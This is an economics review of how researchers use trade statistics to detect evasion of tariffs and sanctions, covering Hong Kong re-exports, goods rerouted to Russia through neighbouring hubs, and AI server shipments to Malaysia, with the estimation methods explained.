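Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, asked why so much trade passes through hubs. In their sample, about 23% of exports to mainland China between 1996 and 2001 went through Hong Kong. Some traders used Hong Kong to save on transport or because its dealers knew the Chinese market. But those dealers may also have known how to get goods into China without paying the full tariff. China charged the same tariff whether goods came directly or through Hong Kong, so an honest importer had no tax reason to prefer Hong Kong.

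The longer working paper, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2007), sets out the trader's choice. Evading a tariff rate τ on goods worth V saves τV. It costs a fixed amount C, a fraction γ of the tariff (a middleman's cut, for example), and an amount η that differs between traders. A trader evades if

*η ≤ (1 − γ)τV − C*

A higher tariff makes evasion worthwhile for more traders, so a larger share of trade should go through Hong Kong. For each product and year, the researchers calculated that share:

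*indirect export rate = exports via Hong Kong ÷ (exports via Hong Kong + direct exports)*

The data on direct exports came from the records of 29 exporting countries, and the data on indirect exports came from Hong Kong's records, which gave the country of origin. In the main estimate, one extra percentage point of tariff raised the indirect export rate by 0.29 percentage points. At an average tariff of 19%, evasion would account for 5.5 of the 23 percentage points in the indirect export rate, or almost a quarter of the indirect trade.

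A quarter is probably a high estimate. The main estimate comes from comparing different products within an industry, and highly taxed products may need middlemen for reasons other than evasion. When Fisman and colleagues followed the same products over time, the estimate fell to 0.11, or to 0.17 when they compared only 1996 with 2001. By the same multiplication, evasion would account for about 9% or 14% of the indirect trade. These lower estimates may be too low, though, because China sometimes changed tariffs mid-year, which makes the yearly comparison less accurate.

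Tariff exemptions again provide a good check. The estimate was 0.44 among the products with the fewest exemptions, while the tariff had no clear effect among those that almost always entered China tariff-free. The effect also appeared for standardized goods, which require less expertise from a dealer.

The indirect export rate rose more slowly at high tariffs. The economist Martin Feldstein suggested to the researchers that, when tariffs are high, more evaders may smuggle goods outright, which keeps them out of Hong Kong's records. The same could happen under export controls, because a ban gives traders a reason to evade much as an extremely high tariff does. A ban also gives exporters in the hub a reason to falsify their records, and the Hong Kong study depended on accurate records.

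### Why few countries report re-exports

Fisman and colleagues could not extend their work to many other hubs because most hubs don't publish their re-exports separately. They needed the hub's own figures because other countries' records generally don't show which hub goods passed through.

Collecting these figures takes extra work. An ordinary export declaration gives the product, its value and its destination, but to classify the shipment as a re-export, officials also need to know that the goods came from abroad and that nobody substantially changed them. A distributor may have mixed identical boards from several countries in one warehouse, or installed them in a server, in which case it may be unclear whether they are still the same product. Governments mostly tax imports, so they have little revenue at stake in how exports are classified. Hong Kong has a stronger reason to separate re-exports,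 because its total exports would otherwise be a very poor guide to what it makes.

Without separate figures, researchers who see Turkey sell more pumps to Russia cannot tell whether the pumps are German or Turkish.

### Linking European exports to Russian imports

Ito (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, a paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI. Ito first examined the two legs of the journey separately, using trade data by six-digit product code for 2019–2024. After the 2022 sanctions, EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia were 73% lower than expected from trade in other goods and with other destinations. Exports of those goods to Russia were 63% higher from three countries on the Caspian Sea (Azerbaijan, Iran and Kazakhstan), 45% higher from China, 84% higher from India and 88% higher from Turkey.

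But EU exports to these countries had not risen to match. EU exports of sanctioned goods to the Caspian countries were only about 6% higher, and there was no clear overall rise for China, India or Turkey. However, EU exports to China were about 26% higher for a group of 50 "high-priority" products that can be used in weapons, including microelectronics.

Even if both legs had grown, they might have involved different goods. Kazakhstan could have imported more European pumps while selling Russia more valves of its own. Ito therefore matched the legs product by product. For each hub, the data pair every country that supplied a product with every country that bought it. One row might show that Kazakhstan imported $20 million of a product from Germany in 2022 and exported $10 million of the same product to Russia. Ito then estimated

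*ln(exports) = β₀ + β₁ ln(imports) + β₂ ln(imports) × R + fixed effects + error*

R equals 1 for sanctioned products that the hub bought from the EU and sold to Russia from 2022 onwards, and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between pairs of partners in each product, and yearly changes that affect a whole product or group of partners. β₂ is meant to measure the extra link between imports and exports that roundabout trade creates.

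| Hub | β₂, all sanctioned goods | β₂, high-priority goods | β₂, "economically critical" industrial goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 0.021 | −0.001 (not significant) | 0.064 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| China | 0.016 | 0.032 | −0.007 |
| India | 0.029 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Turkey | 0.030 | 0.077 | −0.009 |

A coefficient of 0.03 means that a 1% increase in imports from the EU is associated with a 0.03% increase in exports to Russia. If a hub buys $100 million of a product from the EU and sells $50 million of it to Russia, an extra $1 million of imports would be associated with only $15,000 of extra exports to Russia. Ito concludes that roundabout trade was limited and that Russia mostly found other suppliers. Exports from the friendly countries made up for about half of the EU's $20 billion decline in 2022 and for almost all of it in 2023.

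That conclusion is plausible, but β₂ does not isolate transshipment, because the equation has no separate term for a general rise in a hub's exports of sanctioned goods to Russia after 2022. If Turkish factories sold Russia more of their own products, exports would rise in the rows where R changes from 0 to 1, and β₂ could be positive even if no European goods passed through Turkey.

The method can also miss real diversion. A smuggler can break the link between the hub's import and export records by changing the product code inside the hub or shipping the goods out undeclared. Small illicit flows are also hard to detect in a large economy. If Chinese factories buy $1 billion of a European component every year, sending another $10 million to Russia raises China's imports of it by just 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Yet $10 million of the right component might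 matter a great deal to a Russian weapons maker.

### Too many apples in Belarus

The consumption test looks for goods that seem to have stayed in the hub. Lukaszuk's *You can smuggle but you can't hide* applied it to the sanctions that followed Russia's first invasion of Ukraine in 2014. That August, Russia banned many foods from the EU, the United States and other countries. Russia was both the target and the country enforcing the ban, so smugglers had to deceive Russian customs. Belarus shares a customs union with Russia but did not join the ban.

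Belarusian records show apple exports to Russia rising fivefold, while Russian records show these imports doubling in 2014 and soon returning to their old level. Belarus also began to report importing apples from unlikely places such as Ecuador and Sierra Leone, apparently based on forged certificates. After Russia complained, Belarus seems to have suppressed some of its export data. By 2017 its recorded imports exceeded its recorded exports by 425,000 tonnes, nearly seven times the gap before the ban. That is about 45 kilograms per person in a population of roughly 9.5 million, in addition to the domestic harvest.

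Different tests would have flagged the same trade in different years. While Belarus still recorded its apple exports, they rose with its apple imports. After it stopped recording them, the imported apples appeared to stay in Belarus.

Lukaszuk distinguishes five ways of evading sanctions and looked for four of them in the data.

| Channel | Expected trace in trade data | Estimated value, August 2014 to December 2016 |
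|---|---|---|
| Direct smuggling | Importer's and exporter's records of direct trade move apart | $187 million |
| Visible re-exports | Recorded trade rises both into and out of the hub | $92 million through Kazakhstan |
| Indirect smuggling | Goods enter the hub, but one or both records of the onward trip are missing | $164 million through Belarus and $39 million through Georgia |
| Misclassification | Trade rises in similar products that are not banned | No convincing evidence; tested only for Western export sanctions |
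| Black market | None | Not measurable |

The total is $482 million, or 8.56% of the $5.633 billion of trade that Lukaszuk estimates Russia's food ban eliminated. Lukaszuk calls the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and some of the choices behind them affect the result. For example, Kazakhstan's imports of banned foods from the West rose by $163 million, while its exports of them to Russia rose by $92 million. Lukaszuk counted the lower figure, since goods must be both imported from the West and exported to Russia to be re-exports.

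The choice of which imports to count for Belarus matters more. Its net imports of the banned foods from all countries were about $771 million higher than they would otherwise have been, but Lukaszuk counted only the $164 million increase in imports from the eleven Western countries in the study. This leaves out any Western food with a false declared origin, such as Polish apples with Ecuadorian papers. Using $771 million instead would bring the total to about $1.09 billion, or 19% of the lost trade. That is probably too high, because Belarus may really have bought more from other countries, and a wider search for implausible origins found no increase after the ban.

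Net imports can also rise for lawful reasons. A Belarusian dairy could buy EU milk, make cheese and sell it to Russia, so the milk would enter Belarus under one code and leave under another. If processing explained the rise in net imports, the rise should have been larger for intermediate goods, but Lukaszuk found no clear difference. Belarusians could also have eaten Polish apples and sold their own crop to Russia. Imports and exports would then both rise, which could look like transshipment in the co-movement test, but net imports would not change.

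Chinese oil statistics are an even clearer case of impossible quantities, because they have recorded more crude oil from Malaysia than Malaysia produces. Malaysia can lawfully re-export foreign oil, but under the usual rule China should then name the country where the oil was extracted. Analysts who track tankers attribute most of the excess to Iranian oil, which ships transfer to other vessels off the Malaysian coast. The trade figures alone show that much of this oil cannot be Malaysian, but identifying it as Iranian requires the tanker evidence.

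### What a six-digit code can hide

Apples are easy to study because Russia banned all apples from the countries concerned. Lukaszuk had much less success with the West's own sanctions, which covered dual-use goods only if they were for military purposes. These goods were spread over 756 six-digit codes, which also included legal civilian sales. Direct exports to Russia under those codes were slightly higher than expected, and Lukaszuk could not tell whether the sanctions had failed or the codes were too broad.

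AI servers present the same difficulty. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) measures AI-related trade as the total under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which also contain ordinary servers and computer parts. A narrower code does not necessarily help. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, but the Federal Reserve notes that imports under it are far lower than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest, probably because most of the chips arrive inside cards and servers.

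More detailed codes still need interpretation. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) uses a language model to decide which ten-digit American codes cover products for AI infrastructure. Even a perfect list would include many products that anyone may sell to China. Each country also sets its own digits after the sixth, so one country's ten-digit code may have no equivalent in another.

Countries also classify the same goods differently. The Federal Reserve's data for July 2025 show how far apart two sets of records can be:

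| Code | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwanese exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $8.94 billion | $3.86 billion |
| 8471.80 | $1.02 billion | $4.63 billion |
| 8473.30 | $2.96 billion | $4.79 billion |
| Total | $12.92 billion | $13.28 billion |

The totals differ by less than 3%. But in 8471.50 alone, $5.1 billion of goods appear to be missing from Taiwan's export records in a single month, even though nobody needs to smuggle servers on this route. That is more than the discrepancy between Malaysia's and China's server records, which was $3.2 billion over two years.

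Average prices can help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Suppose AI servers cost $250,000 each and ordinary servers $10,000, and a hub imports 1,000 machines for $30 million. About 83 of them must be AI servers, which would make up 8% of the machines but almost 70% of the value. The calculation requires both prices and a reliable count of machines, but customs records of quantities are often poor.

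### Servers entering Malaysia

According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Laptops fall under the same trade heading but probably explain little of the increase, since the entire heading was worth so little in 2023. Ordinary servers complicate the figures more, because new data centres buy those too.

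Part of the rise reflects the worldwide AI boom. In the Federal Reserve's data, Taiwan's AI-related exports to countries other than the United States almost tripled between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. If the trade with Malaysia had grown at that rate, it would have reached roughly $1.2 billion in March 2025, about $0.7 billion less than it did. This comparison is rough because it sets one month against a quarter and the product codes differ. The extra $0.7 billion is also not an estimate of diversion, because lawful imports can grow faster than average in a country that had almost no AI data centres.

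Tom's Hardware found that exports took off in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls. Smuggling would explain this timing, but so would lawful renting. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips had a new reason to rent them in Malaysia, and Tom's Hardware cites media reports that Chinese clients are the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres. Buyers may also have stockpiled in March 2025, before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May.

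The co-movement test is difficult to apply here. Fisman and colleagues could compare thousands of products, but AI servers fall under only a few codes, so a researcher would have to compare months or hubs instead. Malaysia's recorded exports are also a poor guide to where the servers went, because they fall far short of China's recorded imports. Even China's figure, $3.8 billion over two years, equals only about two months of Malaysia's computer imports from Taiwan at the March 2025 rate. The two countries' records therefore leave most of the machines unaccounted for, and the remaining question is whether Malaysia could have used them itself.

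Electricity is the main limit on how many servers a country can use. If all $1.87 billion had been spent on AI servers at $250,000 each, it would have bought about 7,500 machines with 60,000 chips in total. A server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts, so one month's imports would need 75 megawatts, and a year of imports at that rate would need 900 megawatts, before cooling. TrendForce put Malaysia's imports of Nvidia processors in April 2025 at a record $2.74 billion, which would require about 110 megawatts at the same price per eight chips.

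An analyst could compare these figures with the data-centre capacity that came into service over the same period. If Malaysia had added far less than the servers would need, many of them must have been in storage or left the country. Announced projects would be a poor measure of capacity, because a site planned for 500 megawatts may have only one small building in operation. Even sufficient capacity would not prove that the servers had stayed, because operators could have filled the buildings with other equipment or left them partly empty.

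The growth of Malaysia's data centres makes the test much weaker for AI servers than it was for apples. DIGITIMES's *AI硬體出口旺、資料中心投資不減 馬來西亞成東南亞之星* (2026) describes Johor as the first choice for data-centre investment. Demand for apples changes slowly, so a sevenfold jump in net imports stands out, but Malaysia's demand for AI servers began near zero, so there is no normal level to compare imports with.

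Counting installed chips would avoid guessing at demand, but public counts are too incomplete. The Federal Reserve uses Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers. On that list, capacity outside the United States, China and the EU roughly tripled between March 2024 and March 2025, growing by the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s. That equals two months of Malaysian imports at the March 2025 rate, if all the imported machines were AI servers. But the list covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. If coverage was similar in these countries, the true increase was between 600,000 and 1.2 million H100s. That range is far too wide to show whether tens of thousands of chips are missing from Malaysia. A count at a single company, as with Megaspeed, can be much more informative.

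Malaysia's own factories complicate the calculation further. Its total exports in September 2026 were 54.5% higher than a year earlier because of demand for AI products, according to DIGITIMES's *AI需求帶動大馬出口創新高 9月年增54.5%* (2026). A board that arrives from Taiwan may leave for the United States inside a server assembled in Johor. It enters under the code for parts and leaves under the code for computers, at a higher value. Subtracting computer exports from computer imports will therefore underestimate how many computers Malaysia kept, while the same calculation for parts will overestimate how many parts it kept.

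Figures from 2026 suggest that the surge of early 2025 did not continue steadily. Malaysia's imports of capital goods, the broad class that should include finished servers, were 20.7% lower in January than a year earlier, 15.4% higher in February and 18.3% lower in May, when they totalled RM18.5 billion (DOSM, 2026). Meanwhile, Taiwan's total exports rose by 44.2% in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up a third of them, according to *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026).

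Servers make up enough of Malaysia's capital-goods imports to affect the total. The March 2025 shipments from Taiwan were worth about RM8 billion, while capital-goods imports usually come to between RM14 billion and RM23 billion a month. But a few aircraft or machinery for a new chip factory can also move the total. If server imports did fall, tighter controls may have reduced diversion, or data centres may have finished a round of purchases. Malaysian factories may also have begun to import parts and assemble more of the servers themselves. Parts generally count as intermediate goods, and Malaysia's imports of those rose by 14.4% in May.

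## Comparing controlled goods with other goods before and after controls

Whether Malaysia's server imports in 2025 were suspiciously high depends on how many servers it would have imported without diversion. Nobody can observe that number, but economists can estimate it from goods that the controls did not cover and countries that played no part in the evasion. Most of this work concerns the sanctions on Russia, which covered thousands of products within months and so gave economists many products to compare.

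### Three contrasts at once

Suppose European countries ban sales of certain machines to Russia, and their exports of those machines to a neighbouring hub then rise from $10 million to $18 million a year.

| European exports (invented figures) | Year before | Year after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled machines to the hub | $10 million | $18 million | 1.8 |
| Other goods to the hub | $20 million | $24 million | 1.2 |
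| Controlled machines to the rest of the world | $1,000 million | $1,250 million | 1.25 |
| Other goods to the rest of the world | $2,000 million | $2,000 million | 1.0 |

The first row shows an 80% rise, but the hub also bought 20% more of everything else, perhaps because its economy was growing. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 removes this growth and leaves 1.5. In the rest of the world, trade in the controlled machines also outgrew trade in other goods, by a factor of 1.25. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 leaves 1.2, so the hub bought 20% more of the machines than expected from the other three rows, or $18 million instead of $15 million. The triple difference, which uses all three contrasts, therefore suggests $3 million of suspicious trade, compared with $8 million from the simple before-and-after comparison.

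With logarithms, the divisions become subtractions, hence the name:

*(ln 1.8 − ln 1.2) − (ln 1.25 − ln 1.0) = 0.18*

A triple-difference estimate of leakage can still include lawful trade if an unrelated event affects only the controlled goods, only in the hub and only after the controls begin. If the hub started building a pipeline that year and needed those machines, the whole $3 million could be lawful.

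### EU exports to Russia and its neighbours

Chupilkin and colleagues made this comparison for exports from the EU and the UK to Russia and to three of its partners in a customs union: Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Leaving out a separate term for Georgia, their equation was

*ln(exports) = β₁ (S × Russia) + β₂ (S × hub) + α(product, importer) + α(product, month) + α(importer, month) + error*

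S equals 1 for a product from the month after the EU sanctioned it, and 0 otherwise. β₁ measures how exports of sanctioned products to Russia changed relative to the prediction, and β₂ measures the same change for exports to the three hubs.

The α terms are three sets of fixed effects, which serve the same purpose as the divisions in the example. The product–importer effects remove lasting differences, such as Kazakhstan always buying a lot of drilling equipment. The product–month effects remove changes that affect a product everywhere, such as a worldwide shortage of engine parts. The importer–month effects remove changes in everything a country buys, such as those caused by a recession, a stronger currency or the arrival of many Russian emigrants. The equation can't include a fourth set for each product in each country in each month, because that set would also absorb the leakage.

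Chupilkin and colleagues describe the fall in exports to Russia as about 80% steeper for sanctioned goods than for others, and the rise in exports to the hubs as about 30% greater. These figures are log differences read as percentages, an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. The estimate of β₁ was −0.785, and *e*<sup>−0.785</sup> ≈ 0.46, so sanctioned exports to Russia fell by about 54% relative to the prediction. The estimate of β₂, 0.286, corresponds to a rise of about 33%. The fall in sanctioned exports came on top of a general collapse in which total EU and UK exports to Russia more than halved.

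Several checks suggest that goods were rerouted through the hubs and that the rise in exports was not a coincidence. Monthly estimates show no diverging trends between sanctioned and other goods before March 2022. Exports of sanctioned goods to the hubs then rose almost at once relative to other goods, and the gap grew through the summer. The researchers found no similar pattern for Azerbaijan, Mongolia or Turkey, which also border Russia by land or sea but are outside the customs union. They also found none for Georgia, which had received Russian emigrants much as Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic had, so purchases by emigrants are an unlikely explanation. The hubs' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose by about 75% more than those of other goods, though records of trade inside the customs union are incomplete.

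*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), an update that runs to the end of 2023, separates products by how often their buyers use letters of credit. These are payment guarantees that require banks to check the parties. The excess in exports to the hubs was about 21% for products that rely heavily on such letters and 55% for the rest. Ordinary growth in Kazakh or Armenian demand would be unlikely to produce this difference.

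The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The researchers counted a six-digit code as sanctioned even if the ban covered only part of it (champagne but not prosecco, for example), so lawful sales of the unbanned goods probably dilute the estimates. A log regression also drops months without trade, which make up half or more of the observations, and gives a tiny product line as much weight as a huge one. The 2024 update adds a Poisson regression, which keeps the zeros and gives large flows more weight. With this method, the estimated excess falls from about 38% to 25% for all sanctioned goods, and from 38% to a statistically insignificant 5% for dual-use goods. Exports had grown sharply in many small dual-use product lines, but the total value of dual-use exports had not clearly outpaced that of other goods.

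### How much of the lost trade came back

A 33% rise in a small flow may replace very little of a large one. To compare the amounts, Chupilkin and colleagues calculated a substitution ratio:

*substitution ratio = rise in exports to the hubs ÷ fall in direct exports to the target*

The comparison was between March to December 2022 and the average for the same months of 2017–2021, adjusted for inflation. Exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, the UK and the United States to the three hubs rose by $4.3 billion, while direct exports to Russia fell by about $46 billion. The rise was therefore about 9% of the fall overall, but this ratio exceeded 50% for more than 230 product lines. For one class of petrol cars, exports to the hubs rose from under $20 million to $286 million, an increase equal to more than 60% of the $424 million fall in direct exports. In the 2024 update, the overall ratio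 was still below 10%, but the number of product lines above 50% had grown to more than 450.

The ratio uses the whole rise in exports to the hubs, without subtracting the rise for comparable goods and countries, so it includes any growth in the hubs' own demand. European exports of portable computers to the hubs rose from $28 million to $143 million, while those to Russia fell by only $49 million, which gives a ratio of about 235%. Some of the computers may have stayed in Kazakhstan, or Russian buyers who had lost other suppliers may have been buying European stock through the hubs, and the ratio cannot distinguish between these explanations. It can also be high because direct trade in a product was small to begin with.

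Its denominator has a different problem. Direct exports fell partly because Western companies left Russia voluntarily and payments became difficult. If Russians would also have bought fewer cars in a wartime economy, some of the $46 billion was trade nobody was trying to replace, and smugglers met more than 9% of the remaining demand.

The biggest omission is probably trade through other hubs. In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) used trademarks in the records of individual shipments to Russia from outside the customs union, so their data exclude Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. They estimate that Western-branded goods sold by intermediaries in neutral economies offset 20% of the drop in Western trade. Industrial and dual-use goods under neutral brands offset another 23–39%, but this mostly reflects Russia changing suppliers. The 20% and the 9% cannot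 simply be added because they cover different baskets of goods. Even so, the three neighbours evidently handled only part of the rerouted trade.

Adding more countries without comparison groups overstates diversion. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports a count by the newsroom Novaya-Europe of $133 billion in "excessive" Western exports to many friendly or neutral countries, enough to cover all of Russia's losses. Such a count includes export growth unrelated to Russia, and in large economies even modest growth amounts to billions of dollars.

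### Testing both legs against neutral countries

Even a precise estimate of the extra exports to a hub would not prove evasion. German firms that lose Russian customers look for new ones, and some will find them in Turkey. Russian factories that lose German suppliers may turn to Turkish ones. Germany's exports to Turkey and Turkey's exports to Russia can then both grow without any German machine reaching Russia. Economists describe such shifts as changes in multilateral resistance, which depends on how good each country's alternative trading partners are.

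Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, tried to remove this lawful diversion by comparing ten countries friendly to Russia with 86 neutral ones. Neither group imposed sanctions, so both could lawfully pick up business that Western firms had lost. If only lawful diversion were at work, the researchers argue, friendly countries should not have gained more than neutral ones. They studied 44 product codes from the sanctioning countries' list of high-priority military goods, which includes semiconductors and ball bearings. For the leg into Russia, they estimated

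*any exports (1 or 0) = β₁ (after × friendly exporter × Russia) + fixed effects + error*

One set of fixed effects covers each exporter–importer–product combination. The others cover each exporter's sales of a product in a given year and each importer's purchases of it. If Turkey sold more ball bearings to everyone, or Russia bought more from everyone, these effects would absorb the change. A second regression tested whether sanctioning countries became more likely than neutral ones to export to the friendly countries. The estimates, in percentage points, were as follows:

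| Flow | Other goods, 2022–23 | Military goods, 2022–23 | Military goods, 2022 | Military goods, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly countries to Russia | 12.3 | 19.8 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| Sanctioning countries to friendly countries | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Friendly countries' re-exports to Russia | 3.5 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

These figures are changes in the probability that any trade occurs, not in the amount traded. Ten friendly countries and 44 products make 440 possible flows to Russia in a year. An increase of 19.8 points means that about 87 more flows existed than the comparison predicts, but a flow counts the same whether it is worth $500 or $50 million. If China already sold Russia a type of chip in 2021, a tenfold increase in those sales would not affect the result. The measure is therefore good at detecting new routes through small countries but poor at detecting growth in large,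 established ones, where much of the volume may be.

The rise on both legs is reasonable evidence of evasion, and stronger than a rise on either leg alone. But friendly countries may have differed from neutral ones in ways other than their willingness to pass on Western goods. Chinese and Turkish manufacturers make many of these products themselves, and may have had better transport and banking links with Russia than exporters in the neutral group, nearly half of which is African. If they entered the Russian market faster for that reason, β₁ would be positive even without evasion. The two legs also come from separate regressions, so the goods that entered a friendly country may not be the ones that left it. Ito matched the legs product by product and found a weak relationship between them.

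Data on re-exports should help here, since re-exports are by definition goods that the hub did not make. But among the friendly countries, only Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan supplied usable data, and a re-exported good may just as easily have been made in China as in Germany.

Scheckenhofer and colleagues suggest that tighter enforcement may have reduced evasion in 2023. The re-export estimate fell sharply, to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but smugglers may also have learned not to label their goods as re-exports. The estimate for the leg into Russia fell from 21.9 to 17.8 points, which is well within the margin of error, and the estimate for Western exports to friendly countries rose. Monthly data give somewhat better support for a decline. In the 2024 update by Chupilkin and colleagues, the excess in sanctioned exports to the three hubs began to narrow in March 2023,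 just after the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, although it remained substantial.

With 2021 as the only pre-war year, Scheckenhofer and colleagues could not check whether trade in military goods was already growing unusually fast. There is some sign that it was. Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, tested for an effect before the real sanctions by treating March 2021 as the start date. Exports of battlefield goods to Russia had already outgrown other technology exports, by about 24% from countries that later imposed sanctions and 32% from those that did not. Russia may have been stocking up for the war, or recovering from the pandemic.

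### Russia's other suppliers

Korhonen and Simola mainly wanted to know how far other countries had replaced the technology that Russia lost. They used monthly exports of machinery and electronics to Russia from 26 sanctioning and 14 non-sanctioning countries, and compared sanctioned products with other products before and after the invasion. They did not compare exports to Russia with exports elsewhere, so a worldwide boom in a sanctioned product could look like diversion to Russia.

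Non-sanctioning countries' exports of sanctioned products rose about 30% more than their exports of other products, and their exports of battlefield goods rose about 110% more. Both effects disappeared in a Poisson regression because, although exports of the typical sanctioned product grew faster than those of the typical unsanctioned one, the total value of unsanctioned exports grew by a larger percentage. Between 2021 and 2023, these countries' average monthly exports to Russia grew by a third for sanctioned technology, from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion, and by about two thirds for unsanctioned technology, from $0.6 billion to $1.0 billion.

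Sanctioning countries' monthly exports of the same sanctioned products fell from $2.4 billion to $0.3 billion. Other suppliers made up about $0.8 billion of the $2.1 billion lost each month, leaving total exports of these products 27% lower in 2023 than in 2021. Replacement varied widely by product. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that non-sanctioning countries had fully compensated for the loss of a third of all sanctioned products and two thirds of the strategic ones.

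Since export records of this kind do not show who made the goods, the $0.8 billion mixes new suppliers with leakage.

### Heavy leakage and heavy damage

In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) could separate the two because they had Russian customs records of individual shipments, which give both the country that shipped the goods and the country that made them.

Egorov and colleagues first compared sanctioned combinations of product and country, such as German pumps, with unsanctioned ones. They left sanctioned products shipped from ten friendly countries out of the comparison. Shipments of Chinese and Turkish pumps, for example, rose to replace sanctioned ones, so including them would have exaggerated the fall in sanctioned flows. The estimated drop was 55% without these shipments and 62% with them.

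Shipments of sanctioned products from the friendly countries more than doubled relative to the comparison flows. Almost all of this increase was in goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two thirds was in goods made in the sanctioning countries. Importers had reason to conceal a Western origin, so the true share from sanctioning countries may be higher. These data on origin are more direct evidence of leakage than any correlation between a hub's imports and exports.

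The estimates by Egorov and colleagues seem to conflict with the trademark data, in which brands from neutral countries replaced at least as much trade as rerouted Western brands did. Weighting may explain part of the difference, since the estimates describe the typical product line, while a few very large lines, such as Chinese trucks, can dominate a dollar total. A product's brand and origin can also differ. For example, a Western-branded laptop made in China and shipped from there does not appear as rerouted in customs records.

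Despite this leakage, total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% relative to other products, so new routes and suppliers made up for only about half the loss. To measure the effect on production, Egorov and colleagues compared firms that had imported later-sanctioned goods before the war with firms that had not, allowing for differences between industries. The exposed firms lost about 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost nearly 20%. Their suppliers and customers also lost sales. Controls can therefore seriously damage the target even when leakage is high.

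Imports did not necessarily fall most for the goods that sanctioning governments most wanted to block. Egorov and colleagues found no significant drop in imports of sanctioned components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as critical to Russian weapons. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2024) put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the level before the sanctions. Russia probably worked hardest to get the parts it needed most, so an average across thousands of products can seriously understate leakage of the most important ones.

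A surge in demand can hide the effect of sanctions on total imports. Direct shipments of sanctioned semiconductors from the sanctioning countries to Russia fell almost to zero, but Russia's total semiconductor imports rose to roughly twice their 2021 level. The war probably raised demand so much that imports grew despite the sanctions, not because of them, and would have grown further without them.

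### What the design would need for AI chips

The AI boom has had a similar but larger effect on trade in servers, both in China and in the hubs. It undermines all three conditions a researcher would need to apply a triple difference: a stable period before the controls, similar goods that the controls do not cover, and countries that the controls do not affect.

Trade before October 2022 may have been stable, but it is of little use for predicting later trade. Taiwan's monthly computer exports to Malaysia grew about 550-fold between March 2023, after the first controls, and March 2025, an increase of 6.3 in natural logs. An excess of 30%, like the one for Russia's neighbours, is only 0.26 in natural logs. To detect an excess of that size, a researcher would have to predict the log growth of these exports to within about 4%.

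Ordinary servers, which are uncontrolled, are a poor comparison because demand for them did not grow as sharply as demand for AI servers, and because they share a six-digit customs code with the controlled ones. Cooling and electrical equipment for data centres is more promising. Demand for it rises with demand for AI servers, but a smuggler who sends servers on to China has no reason to install cooling for them in Johor. A hub that imported many servers but little cooling equipment would therefore look suspicious. However, the customs codes for this equipment also cover equipment for office buildings and factories, some of it is made locally, and it may arrive many months before the servers.

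Unaffected countries are just as hard to find. Many countries are building AI data centres, but at different times and speeds, and the three sets of fixed effects don't remove a boom in servers that is specific to one country. The controls probably also raised lawful imports of AI servers into Malaysia, where Chinese companies could still rent the chips. A triple difference would count those servers as excess imports even if they all stayed in Johor.

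The small number of products is a further obstacle, separate from the boom. Chupilkin and colleagues had 2,182 sanctioned product codes, so unusual events in individual products could largely average out. AI hardware falls mainly under three codes, so one big data-centre project could determine the result, and the usual margins of error would be of little use.

Shorter comparisons might avoid some of these problems, because demand grows much less over three months than over two years. As a second method, Egorov and colleagues compared products just before and after each was sanctioned with products not yet sanctioned. For AI servers, one usable date is 14 July 2025, when Malaysia began to require export permits. If China's recorded imports of Malaysian servers dropped suddenly after that date while its imports of Malaysian laptops did not, the drop would suggest how much of the earlier trade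 had depended on permits not being required. The drop would not include shipments that continued despite the rule, and it might include lawful sales by exporters who found the paperwork too much trouble.

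## Predicting trade without evasion from a gravity model

A gravity model predicts the trade between two countries from their size, the cost of trading and their alternative trading partners. Unlike a triple difference, it doesn't require researchers to find unaffected goods and countries. They remove a banned route from the model, calculate how much countries would trade if everyone obeyed the controls, and treat recorded trade above that prediction as a possible sign of evasion.

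To measure evasion, economists compare recorded trade with a prediction of trade under the ban but without smuggling. The prediction has to include the ban because the ban also changes lawful trade. Economists use a prediction without the ban when they want to estimate how much trade the ban destroyed.

### Building the equation

If trade cost nothing and all buyers had the same tastes, a country that made 10% of the world's pumps would supply 10% of every other country's purchases. With Yᵢ as the exporter's output, Eⱼ as the importer's spending and Y as the world total,

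*trade from i to j = Yᵢ × Eⱼ ÷ Y*

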